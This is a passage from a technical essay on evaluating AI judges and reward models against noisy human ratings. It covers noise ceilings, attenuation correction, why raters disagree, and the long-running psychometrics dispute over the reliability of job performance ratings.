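|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, GPT-4o | Majority of experts | 66% between experts | 66% to about 90% | 68% |
| RewardBench Chat Hard, best of 40 small reward models | Benchmark's own label | 98% with the label, on 50 hard pairs | At least 89% | 75.4% |
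| OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8 | Three annotators, then senior review of disputes | 83.3% between annotators | At least about 96% | 89.7% |

### Judges scored by correlation

Studies of AI judges in specialist fields often report correlations, which can't be interpreted without knowing how reliable the human ratings are. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies published between 2024 and February 2026. They conclude that agreement between judges and experts was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks.

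That variation could come from the judges or from the experts. For each study, the review recorded the measures of agreement, their values, the number of items and whether experts had validated the judge, but the validation details it describes don't include the reliability of the experts' own ratings. Depending on that reliability, a judge with a correlation of 0.70 could be almost perfect (if it is 0.50) or miss nearly half of the variance it could explain (if it is 0.95). The studies also use different measures, including raw agreement, kappa and several correlations, so their values can't be compared directly even when the experts are equally reliable.

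In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to grade AI and human solutions to law exam cases. To check the judge, they collected three blind reviews for each of 45 solutions. The judge's grades correlated with the human grades at 0.76.

Legal grades are noisy. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 people graded the same 15 exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades fell within a point of the exam's mean. If the noise is normally distributed, both figures imply that individual grades have a standard deviation of about 1.7 to 1.8 points around the mean.

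The ceiling also depends on how much the solutions differ in quality. With Hufeld's level of noise, the possibilities include:

| Standard deviation of true grades | Ceiling against one reviewer | Ceiling against the mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 3 points | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A correlation of 0.76 would be at the ceiling in the top left case. In the bottom right case, the corrected correlation would be 0.80, leaving more than a third of the explainable variance unexplained. The benchmark's reviewers shared a detailed rubric, which may have made them more consistent than Hufeld's graders and raised the ceiling. With only 45 solutions, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.76 also runs from about 0.60 to 0.86, so sampling error alone could make a mediocre judge indistinguishable from an excellent one.

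Nagl and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues, and judges from two providers passed it on human-written solutions. This supports using either judge in place of a single reviewer, but doesn't show that either judge is near the ceiling.

Rater noise can't explain why two AI judges agreed poorly with people in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). Nine people rated 300 answers from a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.967 on average, and the mean of all nine had a reliability of 0.996, so the ceiling on a judge's correlation with that mean is 0.998. Two small judges from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, reached only 0.275 and 0.340. Correcting for rater noise barely changes these figures, so the judges explain about 8% and 12% of the variance in the true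 scores.

Randomness in the judges' own scores isn't the cause either. Tiwari ran each judge three times on every answer. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did on 92.3%. Both consistently scored answers too high, Llama by 23 points and Qwen by 10. That doesn't lower a correlation, but it would matter to anyone using the scores directly.

The nine people agreed unusually closely. In the studies of judgment tasks described earlier, single ratings had reliabilities between about 0.14 and 0.55. GPT-2 may have produced a few good answers among many obviously bad ones, which would make the ratings easy, or the raters may have influenced one another. The conclusion is the same under either explanation. If a single rating had a reliability of only 0.30, the mean of nine would have a reliability of 0.79 and a ceiling of 0.89, and Qwen's corrected correlation would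 still be only 0.38.

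## What if annotators disagree because they want different things?

The ceilings calculated so far treat every disagreement between raters as noise. Some disagreements come from mistakes, but others come from lasting preferences, such as when one person likes short answers and another wants detail. An evaluator given the rater's identity could predict those preferences and score above the usual ceiling.

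Suppose the two responses in each pair differ only in length, and 60% of raters always prefer the shorter one while 40% always prefer the longer one. Two randomly chosen raters agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs. An evaluator with no information about the rater does best by always picking the shorter response, which matches 60% of labels. An evaluator that is given the rater's group can match 100%.

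Suppose instead that everyone prefers the shorter response but carelessly picks it only 60% of the time. Two raters again agree on 52% of pairs and the ceiling is again 60%, but knowing who the rater is no longer helps predict their choice. You can't tell the two cases apart by counting anonymous votes. In both, the evaluator that always picks the shorter response has an accuracy of 100% after the correction for uniform noise, although in the first case 40% of people never want the response it picks.

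### Four parts of a rating

To separate taste from carelessness, the rater noise has to be split further. Write $X_{ijt}$ for the rating that rater $j$ gives item $i$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu$ for the overall average:

$$X_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

If the four parts don't correlate, their variances add up. Which of them count as noise depends on the target:

| Part | Meaning | Target is the population's average view | Target is one person's view |
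|---|---|---|---|
| Item, $a_i$ | How good people on average find the item | Signal | Signal |
| Rater, $b_j$ | How severe the rater is | Noise, unless the same raters score every item | No effect on a correlation |
| Item by rater, $c_{ij}$ | The rater's lasting taste for this item | Noise | Signal |
| Residual, $e_{ijt}$ | Slips, moods and wavering | Noise | Noise |

In an earlier example, the true scores had a variance of 1, and taste and slips each added 0.5. Against one person's ratings, an evaluator has a ceiling of √(1/2) = 0.71 if it predicts the average view, and √(1.5/2) = 0.87 if it has also learned that person's taste.

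If the target is a fact, lasting differences between raters are noise too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar split for categorical labels and gives the example of an annotator without medical knowledge who wrongly rejects a claim about vitamin D each time she sees it.

### Asking the same person twice

If some raters score the same items twice, we can separate taste from slips, because only taste recurs. With the variances above, two sets of ratings from one person correlate at 1.5/2 = 0.75, while ratings from two people correlate at 1/2 = 0.50. The difference, 0.25, is the share of the variance that comes from taste.

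Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, derive the equivalent for labels. They define a person's primary label as the one she would give most often if she labeled the item many times without remembering her previous answers. Suppose she departs from it with probability $f$ each time. With two possible labels, she contradicts herself when exactly one of two answers departs from it, so her rate of self-disagreement is $D = 2f(1-f)$. Solving for $f$ gives:

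$$f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2D}}{2}$$

If the raters with fixed tastes about length also make mistakes on 10% of their answers, they contradict themselves on 18% of repeated pairs, and the formula recovers the 10% error rate from that figure. The ceiling is then 90% for an evaluator that is given the rater's group and 58% for one that isn't. In the other case, where everyone is careless, raters would contradict themselves on 48% of repeated pairs.

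Few preference datasets allow this calculation. Having a rater label the same pair again costs as much as labeling a new pair, and the repeat misleads if she remembers her first answer or has since changed her mind. Publishers also often release only the combined label for each pair, without showing who gave which answer. But a developer needs to repeat only a sample of the labels. If 200 repeats, spread over many raters, show 18% self-disagreement, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from about 7% to 14%.

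A few datasets come close. In one that Chew and colleagues analyzed, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 500 sentence pairs, and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. According to the fitted models, a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own labels. For ambiguous pairs, the odds of disagreeing with the consensus were nine times as high, but the odds of annotators rejecting their own labels were a third lower.

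This suggests that many of the departures were carefully thought-out interpretations. But approving an old explanation is easier than independently reaching the same answer again, so the 7% probably understates inconsistency. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only four annotators, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 21%.

### Removing inconsistency from test labels

Gordon and colleagues use the flip rate to estimate what a test set would look like if everyone always gave their primary label. Suppose six of ten people call a comment toxic, and people contradict themselves on 29.1% of comments with a similar split. The formula gives a flip rate of 17.6%. Random flips pull a vote towards an even split, so the method reverses that pull:

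$$p^* = \frac{p - f}{1 - 2f} = \frac{0.6 - 0.176}{1 - 0.352} = 0.65$$

About 65% of people would then consistently call the comment toxic, and 35% would consistently call it not toxic. An evaluator that gives the majority label could match 65% of the primary labels on this comment.

They applied the method to five datasets and calculated the accuracy of an oracle that always predicts the majority label. Measured against a majority vote, the oracle is 100% accurate by definition. On webpages rated for adult content, it matches 79.1% of individual labels and 79.5% of estimated primary labels. Correcting for inconsistency therefore recovers only 0.4 of the missing 21 points, so nearly all the disagreement on this task seems to be stable.

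For 50 articles rated for credibility, the oracle's accuracy rises from 49.1% to 62.6%, but this figure is less trustworthy. The dataset has no repeat labels, so Gordon and colleagues estimated the flip rate from a recommender-style model's errors in predicting each person's labels. On the adult-content data, this method gave a flip rate of 22.6%, while real repeats gave 5.4%. The method probably overstates inconsistency because it counts unusual personal tastes as flips.

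Their best-known result concerns Jigsaw's toxicity data, which include about 100,000 repeated labels. A classifier's AUC fell from 0.973 against combined labels to 0.726 against estimated primary labels, and the oracle's AUC was 0.734. They call the oracle's scores the highest possible, which is true of accuracy but not of AUC. AUC measures how well comments are ranked, so an evaluator that ranked them by the share of people who find them toxic would beat an oracle that gives only yes-or-no answers. The classifier may therefore be more than 0.008 below its ceiling.

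The validation used 2,662 cases in which someone had labeled the same comment at least three times. The method moved the oracle's accuracy only 27% closer to the value computed from people's most frequent answers.

### Why people disagree about AI responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe *Diverging Preferences*, which first appeared in October 2024, as the first study of why people disagree in general preference data. They obtained the individual labels for two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each rated by four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each rated by three to five. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone's preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

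They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
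| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. None of the ten categories covers careless rating, since "errors" means errors in the responses. Most pairs differ somewhat in length or format, so someone looking for a cause of disagreement will usually find one, even if the dissenting vote was a misclick. The evidence would be stronger if the same annotators consistently took the same side, or if the pairs they disagreed on differed more in length than the pairs they agreed on.

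The second half of the study tests whether automatic evaluators detect these disputes. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained to predict combined ratings gave the two responses scores that differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 when their preferences diverged. The difference was 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie, so the model treated disputes more like clear wins than like ties. Similarly, an AI judge on MultiPref named a winner about as often when raters diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

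Confident scores on disputed pairs don't prove that people want different things. If disputes came only from random slips, equally likely on every pair, a perfect reward model would also give disputed and agreed pairs similar margins, because nothing in the text would distinguish them. A better test is whether any model can predict the disputes. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a distribution of rewards reached between 0.55 and 0.65. The disputes are partly predictable, so such random slips can't explain all of them, but they could still include pairs that everyone finds hard, where people guess.

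### Reward models that predict the spread

The usual reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The model therefore has to represent a 60/40 split with similar scores, whether people are split into groups with opposing preferences or all find the responses nearly equal.

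A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which represents how much people's opinions of it vary. The probability that people prefer response 1 is:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that pairwise choices can't determine both the means and the standard deviations. Doubling all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a large gap with wide disagreement looks the same as a small gap with narrow disagreement.

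They solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels that record whether a single response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and +1. If 84% of people would place a response above the low bar and 16% above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so opinions of that response are more divided.

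In their experiments, however, AI models produced the labels for the two bars by scoring each response and comparing the score with two cutoffs. These labels measure how highly an AI model rates a response, not how many people would place it above each bar. The proof that the method recovers the spread assumes that the labels and the preferences reflect the same distribution of opinion, so the learned spread may not measure human disagreement.

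The method did improve accuracy. After training on HelpSteer3, another dataset with several raters per pair, the best version scored 83.8% on RewardBench, against 79.4% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On a benchmark of human preferences, the three versions scored between 61.4% and 63.0%, against 60.9% for the ordinary model. But the ordinary model was not given the AI models' scores, so part of the gain may come from that extra information about quality. Giving the same scores to an ordinary reward model would show how much.

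### When one rater finds several answers defensible

A single person may also consider more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences between people, mistakes, and the effect of forcing a rater to choose one option when she would accept several.

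Suppose every rater thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible for a set of comments, but 80% choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. A judge that labels the comments "toxic" matches only 20% of the raters' labels, even though every rater finds its answer defensible. Repeat ratings don't solve this, because a rater who switches between two acceptable answers looks inconsistent. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method, which gives no credit for an answer that the person would accept but chooses less often.

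Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every reasonable option, or adding an option such as "maybe" for when both answers are defensible. They prove that it's impossible to work out from forced choices alone which sets of answers people would accept, even when raters make no mistakes. In their simulations, forced choices distorted the ranking of judges more than rater mistakes did. Rater mistakes affect only the human labels, so they tend to lower all judges' scores alike. Forced choices also affect the judges' own answers, and when both options are acceptable, a judge may lean the opposite way from people.

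They also tested five AI judges on real toxicity ratings. The data contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how often people who didn't choose "toxic" would have accepted it. When they assumed 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions matched people's most often. At 30%, Mistral Small did best, with 84% against Sonnet's 55%. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models. It reports that, in the worst case, choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement produces results 31% worse than choosing one with ratings that allow several answers.

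### Is the average a fair summary?

One argument for averaging is that many products have to give everyone the same answer. In the 60/40 example, always choosing the shorter response satisfies more people than any other rule that ignores who is asking, and it counts every person equally. Averaging also keeps one careless rater from deciding a label.

The argument against it is that the same people lose every time. The evaluator that always picks the shorter response scores 60% overall, but 100% for the group that prefers shorter responses and 0% for the group that prefers longer ones. If the disagreement came from carelessness, that evaluator would score 60% for everyone. An evaluator that picked the shorter response on 60% of pairs and the longer one on the rest would score 60% for the first group and 40% for the second, which is 52% overall. Its overall score is lower because it sometimes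 gives the minority what it wants, so a developer who looks only at that score would reject it.

A mean rating can reflect a minority's strong preferences better than a majority vote. If 60% of annotators prefer the shorter response by one point and 40% prefer the longer one by four, the majority vote favors the shorter response but the mean favors the longer one. Zhang and colleagues found such strong opposition, with raters significantly preferring opposite responses, on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

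Researchers also disagree about whether to keep disputed items in a test. Zhang and colleagues want general benchmarks to drop them, because AI judges can penalize a model for following a reasonable policy. In WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, 21 of the 50 prompts that their method flagged as most divisive involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse. The judge preferred the compliant response in all 21. Gordon and colleagues object that filtering hides beliefs that users still hold. Filtering makes sense for a test of capability, but a forecast made from the filtered test would overestimate how many users will be satisfied.

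Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that how researchers handle disagreement among annotators should depend on the task. If annotators are counting how often a name appears in a document, dissent is an error that researchers should remove. But annotators' backgrounds legitimately affect whether they judge a sentence to be sexist, so researchers should preserve that disagreement.

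Suppressing disagreement can produce reliable labels that mean little. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence in which coders following detailed rules had high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama. The noise ceiling for those labels would have been high, although few viewers would have agreed with them.

Developers can preserve individual views in training and still produce a single verdict. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes work by Davani and colleagues, who trained models with a separate output for each annotator. The combined predictions were at least as accurate as those of models trained on majority votes, and the outputs tended to vary more when the annotators disagreed more. Testing such a model separately for each annotator or group would also reveal when an overall score of 60% combines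 scores of 100% for some and 0% for others.

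## When does a corrected figure overstate or understate an evaluator?

An attenuation correction doesn't remove error that the raters share, because shared error counts as signal in the reliability estimate. The corrected figure can be too high if the evaluator makes the same error, or too low if it doesn't.

Suppose a panel's mean ratings of a set of responses are the sum of three uncorrelated parts: quality, with a variance of 1; the raters' shared preference for longer responses, with a variance of 0.5; and noise, also with a variance of 0.5. A second panel from the same population would have the same preference for length, so the two panels would share 1.5 of the total variance of 2. The reliability is therefore 0.75, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.87.

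A program that only counts words can track the liking for length perfectly while having no relation to quality. Its covariance with the mean ratings is 0.5, so its raw correlation is 0.5/(√0.5 × √2) = 0.50. Dividing by the ceiling gives 0.58. The table adds two other metrics:

| Metric | Raw correlation with mean ratings | Corrected correlation | Actual correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
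| Counts words | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Measures quality alone | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Copies the raters, including their liking for length | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The corrected figures correctly predict how each metric would correlate with the mean of infinitely many such raters. But as estimates of how well the metrics track quality, they are too high for the word counter and the copying metric and too low for the metric that measures quality alone, which they rank below the copying metric.

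Corrected accuracies have the same problem. In the earlier example of well-written falsehoods, the evaluator that always picks the falsehoods gets a corrected accuracy of 100%.

Dividing by a different number doesn't correct all three metrics. If the developer somehow knew that quality accounts for only half of the variance in the mean ratings, dividing by √0.5 would give the quality metric its correct value of 1.00, but it would also raise the word counter to 0.71 and the copying metric to 1.22. The formula works only if the evaluator is unrelated to everything in the reference except the target, and the word counter and the copying metric are both related to the raters' liking for length.

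A better remedy is to compare responses of equal length. Mean ratings of those responses contain only quality and noise, so the quality metric and the copying metric both have a corrected correlation of 1.00. The word counter gives every response the same score. This remedy works only for errors that the developer has thought of and can measure. It can also remove real differences in quality if longer responses tend to be better.

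Brain researchers also have to decide what counts as signal. A film scene can change every viewer's heart rate or gaze at the same moment, which affects their scans without reflecting the brain activity of interest. Maier and colleagues count such effects as signal because they recur and a model of the film could in principle predict them. They add that researchers judging whether a model is brain-like should count only signals that most people's brains share, which would lower the true ceiling.

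### Evaluators trained on the raters who label the test set

Developers often collect ratings from one group of people, then use some of the items to train an evaluator and the rest to test it. The evaluator is therefore tested on new items rated by people whose tastes already shaped its training.

In an earlier example, true scores had a variance of 1, and lasting taste and careless slips each added 0.5 to the variance of a single rating. The mean of four raters has a reliability of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.89. Suppose one evaluator outputs the true scores, and another adds the average taste of those four raters, which it learned from features such as formatting:

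| Evaluator | Raw, same four raters | Corrected, same four raters | Raw, four new raters | Corrected, four new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the true scores | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Adds the four raters' taste | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Testing with the original raters gives a higher score to the evaluator that is worse for everyone else. To prevent this, the developer has to hold out raters as well as items. If the test ratings end up in the training data, an evaluator could reproduce the raters' slips, giving a raw correlation of 1 and a corrected correlation of 1.12.

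The corrected figure will also overstate an AI judge if raters see the judge's verdict before they rate. Some of the judge's errors then enter the ratings, but the correction assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors.

### What a value above 1 can mean

A corrected correlation can exceed 1 by chance, even if the developer knows the reliability exactly, so a value above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluator has learned from the test raters. A perfect evaluator will score above 1 about half the time. On 50 responses with a ceiling of 0.87, an evaluator with a true corrected correlation of 0.95 will do so about one time in six.

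A reliability estimate that is too low can also push the corrected figure above 1. The developer may have forgotten the Spearman–Brown step, or taken the reliability from a different set of items. In the earlier range-restriction example, four raters had a reliability of 0.80 on varied summaries and 0.29 on similar ones, and an evaluator's raw correlations were also 0.80 and 0.29. Correcting the varied set's result with the similar set's reliability gives 0.80/√0.29 ≈ 1.50 instead of 0.89. Correcting the similar set's result with the varied set's reliability gives 0.32 instead of 0.53, an error that is easily missed because 0.32 looks like an ordinary result.

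Many researchers follow Spearman's advice and set values above 1 to 1. This makes a chance result of 1.02 on 50 responses look the same as a result of 1.15 on 5,000, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Clipping can also leave other evaluators' scores too high. Suppose the best of several metrics has a corrected correlation of 1.15 on thousands of responses, and the developer has ruled out any influence between the metrics and the test raters. The true ceiling must then be at least 15% higher than the estimate, so a metric with a corrected correlation of 0.80 should have at most 0.70. Clipping the best metric's score to 1.00 hides the error in the ceiling and leaves the other metric at 0.80.

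Clipping biases averages over many datasets slightly downward, because it removes errors above 1 but keeps those below. In the example with 50 responses, a perfect evaluator would average about 0.98.

### How uncertain is a corrected correlation?

Suppose a judge's raw correlation is 0.40 and the reliability is between 0.2 and 0.4. The corrected correlation is then between 0.40/√0.4 = 0.63 and 0.40/√0.2 = 0.89, so the judge explains between 40% and 80% of the variance in the true scores.

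An error of that size is common. With three ratings for each of 200 responses, a reliability estimate of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.09, so 0.2 and 0.4 are each roughly one standard error away. The 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.45.

The raw correlation is uncertain too. If $c$ is the corrected correlation and the errors in the raw correlation $r$ and the reliability are unrelated, their standard errors combine approximately as follows:

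$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(c)}{c}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(r)}{r}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\text{rel})}{\text{rel}}\right)^2$$

The factor of 1/4 comes from the square root in the correction, which halves the relative error in the reliability. In the example, the raw correlation has a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.52. Dividing both ends by √0.30 gives 0.52 to 0.94 around a corrected value of 0.73. Including the uncertainty in the reliability widens the interval to 0.43 to 1.03, so the judge could be anywhere from mediocre to perfect.

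Collecting more ratings narrows the interval. With ten ratings for each of the same 200 responses, it would be about 0.60 to 0.87. Spreading the same 2,000 ratings over 667 responses, with three each, would give about 0.57 to 0.89. Adding raters is slightly better than adding responses here, because three ratings per response leave so much noise.

Averaging corrected scores can make the problem worse. Maier and colleagues describe the usual procedure in brain research, which is to divide the score at each recording site by that site's ceiling and then average the ratios. A developer might do the same across rating criteria. Suppose a judge's raw correlation is 0.60 for fluency, with a ceiling of 0.90, and 0.15 for originality, with a ceiling of 0.30. The ratios, 0.67 and 0.50, average 0.58. If the developer underestimates the originality ceiling as 0.10, the originality ratio becomes 1.50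 and the average rises to 1.08. Dividing the average raw correlation by the average ceiling is less sensitive to this error, and the result rises only from 0.63 to 0.75.

### Bootstrapping over items and raters

The formula for the standard error assumes that errors in the raw correlation and the reliability are unrelated, but both usually come from the same responses. A sample with unusually large differences in quality raises both, so part of the error cancels when one is divided by the root of the other. Bootstrapping takes this into account by repeating the whole calculation on resampled data:

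1. Draw as many items as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, keeping each item's ratings with it.
2. Recompute the raw correlation, the reliability and the corrected correlation.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the corrected values.

If every item has its own random raters, resampling items also captures the uncertainty from raters, because new items bring new raters. If the same few people rate everything, the interval describes only how the result would vary if those people rated other items. Deutsch and colleagues' intervals for summarization metrics were far too narrow for a similar reason, because they held the set of systems fixed.

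Drawing raters with replacement as well makes the corrected correlation too low when the panel is small. When the same rater appears twice in a sample, her two copies agree perfectly, which makes the panel look more reliable than it is. The sample also contains fewer different people, so its mean ratings are noisier and the raw correlation falls. If the mean of five raters has a reliability of 0.75, the estimated reliability in the resampled data would be about 0.83, while a perfect evaluator's raw correlation would fall from 0.87 to about 0.79. Its corrected correlation would then be about 0.87 instead of 1.

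Leaving out one rater at a time avoids duplicates. With $k$ raters, let $c_{(-j)}$ be the corrected correlation without rater $j$, and $\bar{c}$ the average of these values. The jackknife formula estimates the standard error due to the choice of raters:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{raters}} = \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(c_{(-j)} - \bar{c}\right)^2}$$

Squaring this, adding the square of the standard error from resampling items, and taking the square root gives a rough total standard error. With only three raters, even this estimate is crude because it depends on three values.

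### The dispute over job performance ratings

Personnel psychologists have argued for decades about which reliability to use in the correction. They check hiring tools, such as interviews and ability tests, by correlating employees' scores with supervisors' ratings of their work. The hiring tool corresponds to the evaluator, the employees to the outputs, and the supervisors to the raters.

Many of their corrections use a figure from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996). The paper combined earlier studies and found that supervisors' ratings of overall performance had a mean interrater reliability of 0.52. At that reliability, a perfect hiring tool would correlate with one supervisor's ratings at √0.52 = 0.72, so the correction multiplies every raw correlation by 1/0.72 = 1.39.

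They also found that ratings by the same person are more consistent than ratings by different people. If a supervisor's repeated ratings correlated at 0.85, for example, correcting with that figure would multiply raw correlations by only 1.08, so a raw correlation of 0.25 would become 0.27 instead of 0.35.

Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argue that the 0.52 isn't a reliability, because supervisors differ in systematic ways that aren't random measurement error. One supervisor may see an employee with customers while another sees only her paperwork. Like the lasting tastes described earlier, such differences recur when the same supervisor rates again, so counting them as error underestimates the reliability.

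Murphy and DeShon show that the correlation between raters can also be too high. This could happen if supervisors share an irrelevant preference, such as for likable employees, just as the raters in the first example share a preference for length. Murphy and DeShon recommend generalizability theory, which estimates each source of variance separately, as in the earlier split of a rating into four parts.

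Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied in the same year. Murphy and DeShon's rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics*, summarizes the objections in that reply. One is that researchers should treat ratings as parallel tests, meaning interchangeable measurements of the same thing, in which case anything two supervisors' ratings don't share is error. Another is that reliability and validity are different concepts. Murphy and DeShon answer that the generalizability model is more general and more realistic than the parallel test model.

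In the length example, 0.75 is the correct reliability because it predicts how well two panels would agree. Whether they agree about quality is a question of validity, which can't be measured by a reliability coefficient. This distinction only justifies calling 0.75 a reliability. Anyone who interprets a corrected correlation as the link between a hiring tool and actual performance still has to assume that what supervisors' ratings have in common is performance.

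In *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings, the Best Estimate Is Still .52*, Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) defend the 0.52 figure by specifying the target. They argue that a company chooses hiring tools to benefit the organization, so it should predict what many possible supervisors would agree on rather than one supervisor's personal view. If that is the target, the correlation between supervisors is the right reliability estimate. They also list five other estimates, ranging from 0.45, which would multiply raw correlations by 1.49, to 0.60, which would multiply them by 1.29.

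They were responding to LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), who object in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization* that researchers accept very low reliabilities because these produce impressive corrected correlations. According to LeBreton and colleagues, earlier findings were that hiring tools explained at most about 16% of the variance in job performance, while many recent studies report that a single tool explains 16% to 36%. To test the correction, LeBreton and colleagues applied it to several tools at once and found that the total explained variance looked suspiciously high.

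A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Shen and colleagues list correlations with performance of 0.37 for mental ability tests, 0.39 for work samples, 0.30 for integrity tests and 0.37 for structured interviews, all before correction for unreliability. If the four tools were unrelated to one another, they would together explain 52% of the variance in supervisors' ratings. Correcting for unreliability by dividing by 0.52 raises this to 99%, which leaves almost nothing for training, luck or the quality of management to explain.

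Shen and colleagues reply that such predictors overlap. They cite a review of more than 200 meta-analyses in which variables correlated at 0.27 on average. If every pair of the four tools correlated at 0.27, the tools would together explain 29% of the variance before correction and 56% after it, which is high but not absurd. An implausible total is therefore a good warning that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that the reliability is wrong. The correlations between the tools could be too low, or other corrections too large.

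Later work found a large error in one of those other corrections, the one for range restriction. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that hiring tools predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought, and this error was the main reason for the earlier overestimates. Researchers can estimate how much hiring has narrowed the range of scores only if they have data on applicants, and they had applied these estimates to studies of current employees, where the narrowing is usually much smaller. About 80% of the studies are of current employees, according to a follow-up article by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues.

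Their estimate for mental ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. They used a reliability of 0.60 instead of 0.52, but that change alone would have lowered the estimate only to 0.48. The long argument about the 0.52 figure therefore concerned a much smaller effect than that of the range correction.

The single average of 0.52 that *Comparative analysis* gave for supervisors in general has also been updated. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combines 132 samples and finds 0.57 for managers, 0.68 for other employees and 0.65 overall. It recommends using figures for the specific job or local setting instead of a single average. For AI evaluators, the equivalent is to estimate reliability from the raters and items in the test set.

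Which side's number is right depends on whether the target is the average view or one person's. Sackett and colleagues also warn against using internal consistency, the agreement between the different scores that one rater gives the same person. A rater who likes a response may give it high marks for clarity, accuracy and tone, and those marks would be consistent even if other raters disagreed.

### Rankings and significance tests

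Dividing every evaluator's score by the same number can't change their order. Shen and colleagues show this with 19 predictors of job performance, from ability tests to handwriting analysis. The ranking is the same with an assumed reliability of 0.52, with 0.80 and with no correction. The same holds for AI evaluators tested on one dataset, unless the developer also corrects for each evaluator's own noise. A developer who only wants to choose the best metric on one dataset can therefore skip the correction.

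Correction can change the ranking of judges tested on different datasets. A judge with a raw correlation of 0.60 against ratings with a reliability of 0.80 has a corrected correlation of 0.67. A second judge, with a raw correlation of 0.50 against ratings with a reliability of 0.40, has a corrected correlation of 0.79. This is one of the best reasons to correct. Shen and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor would reach 0.72 against one supervisor's rating but only 0.65 against one coworker's, so the same raw correlation means different things in the two cases.

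The accuracy of the new order depends on the accuracy of the reliabilities. Sackett and colleagues first corrected the results of assessment centers, where candidates work through simulated tasks, with a reliability of 0.60. They then switched to 0.46, an estimate for managers, because companies mostly use these centers to choose managers. The corrected correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.33, and assessment centers moved from eighth place to joint fourth among hiring tools. Using the 2024 meta-analysis's estimate for managers, 0.57, would give a corrected correlation of only 0.30.

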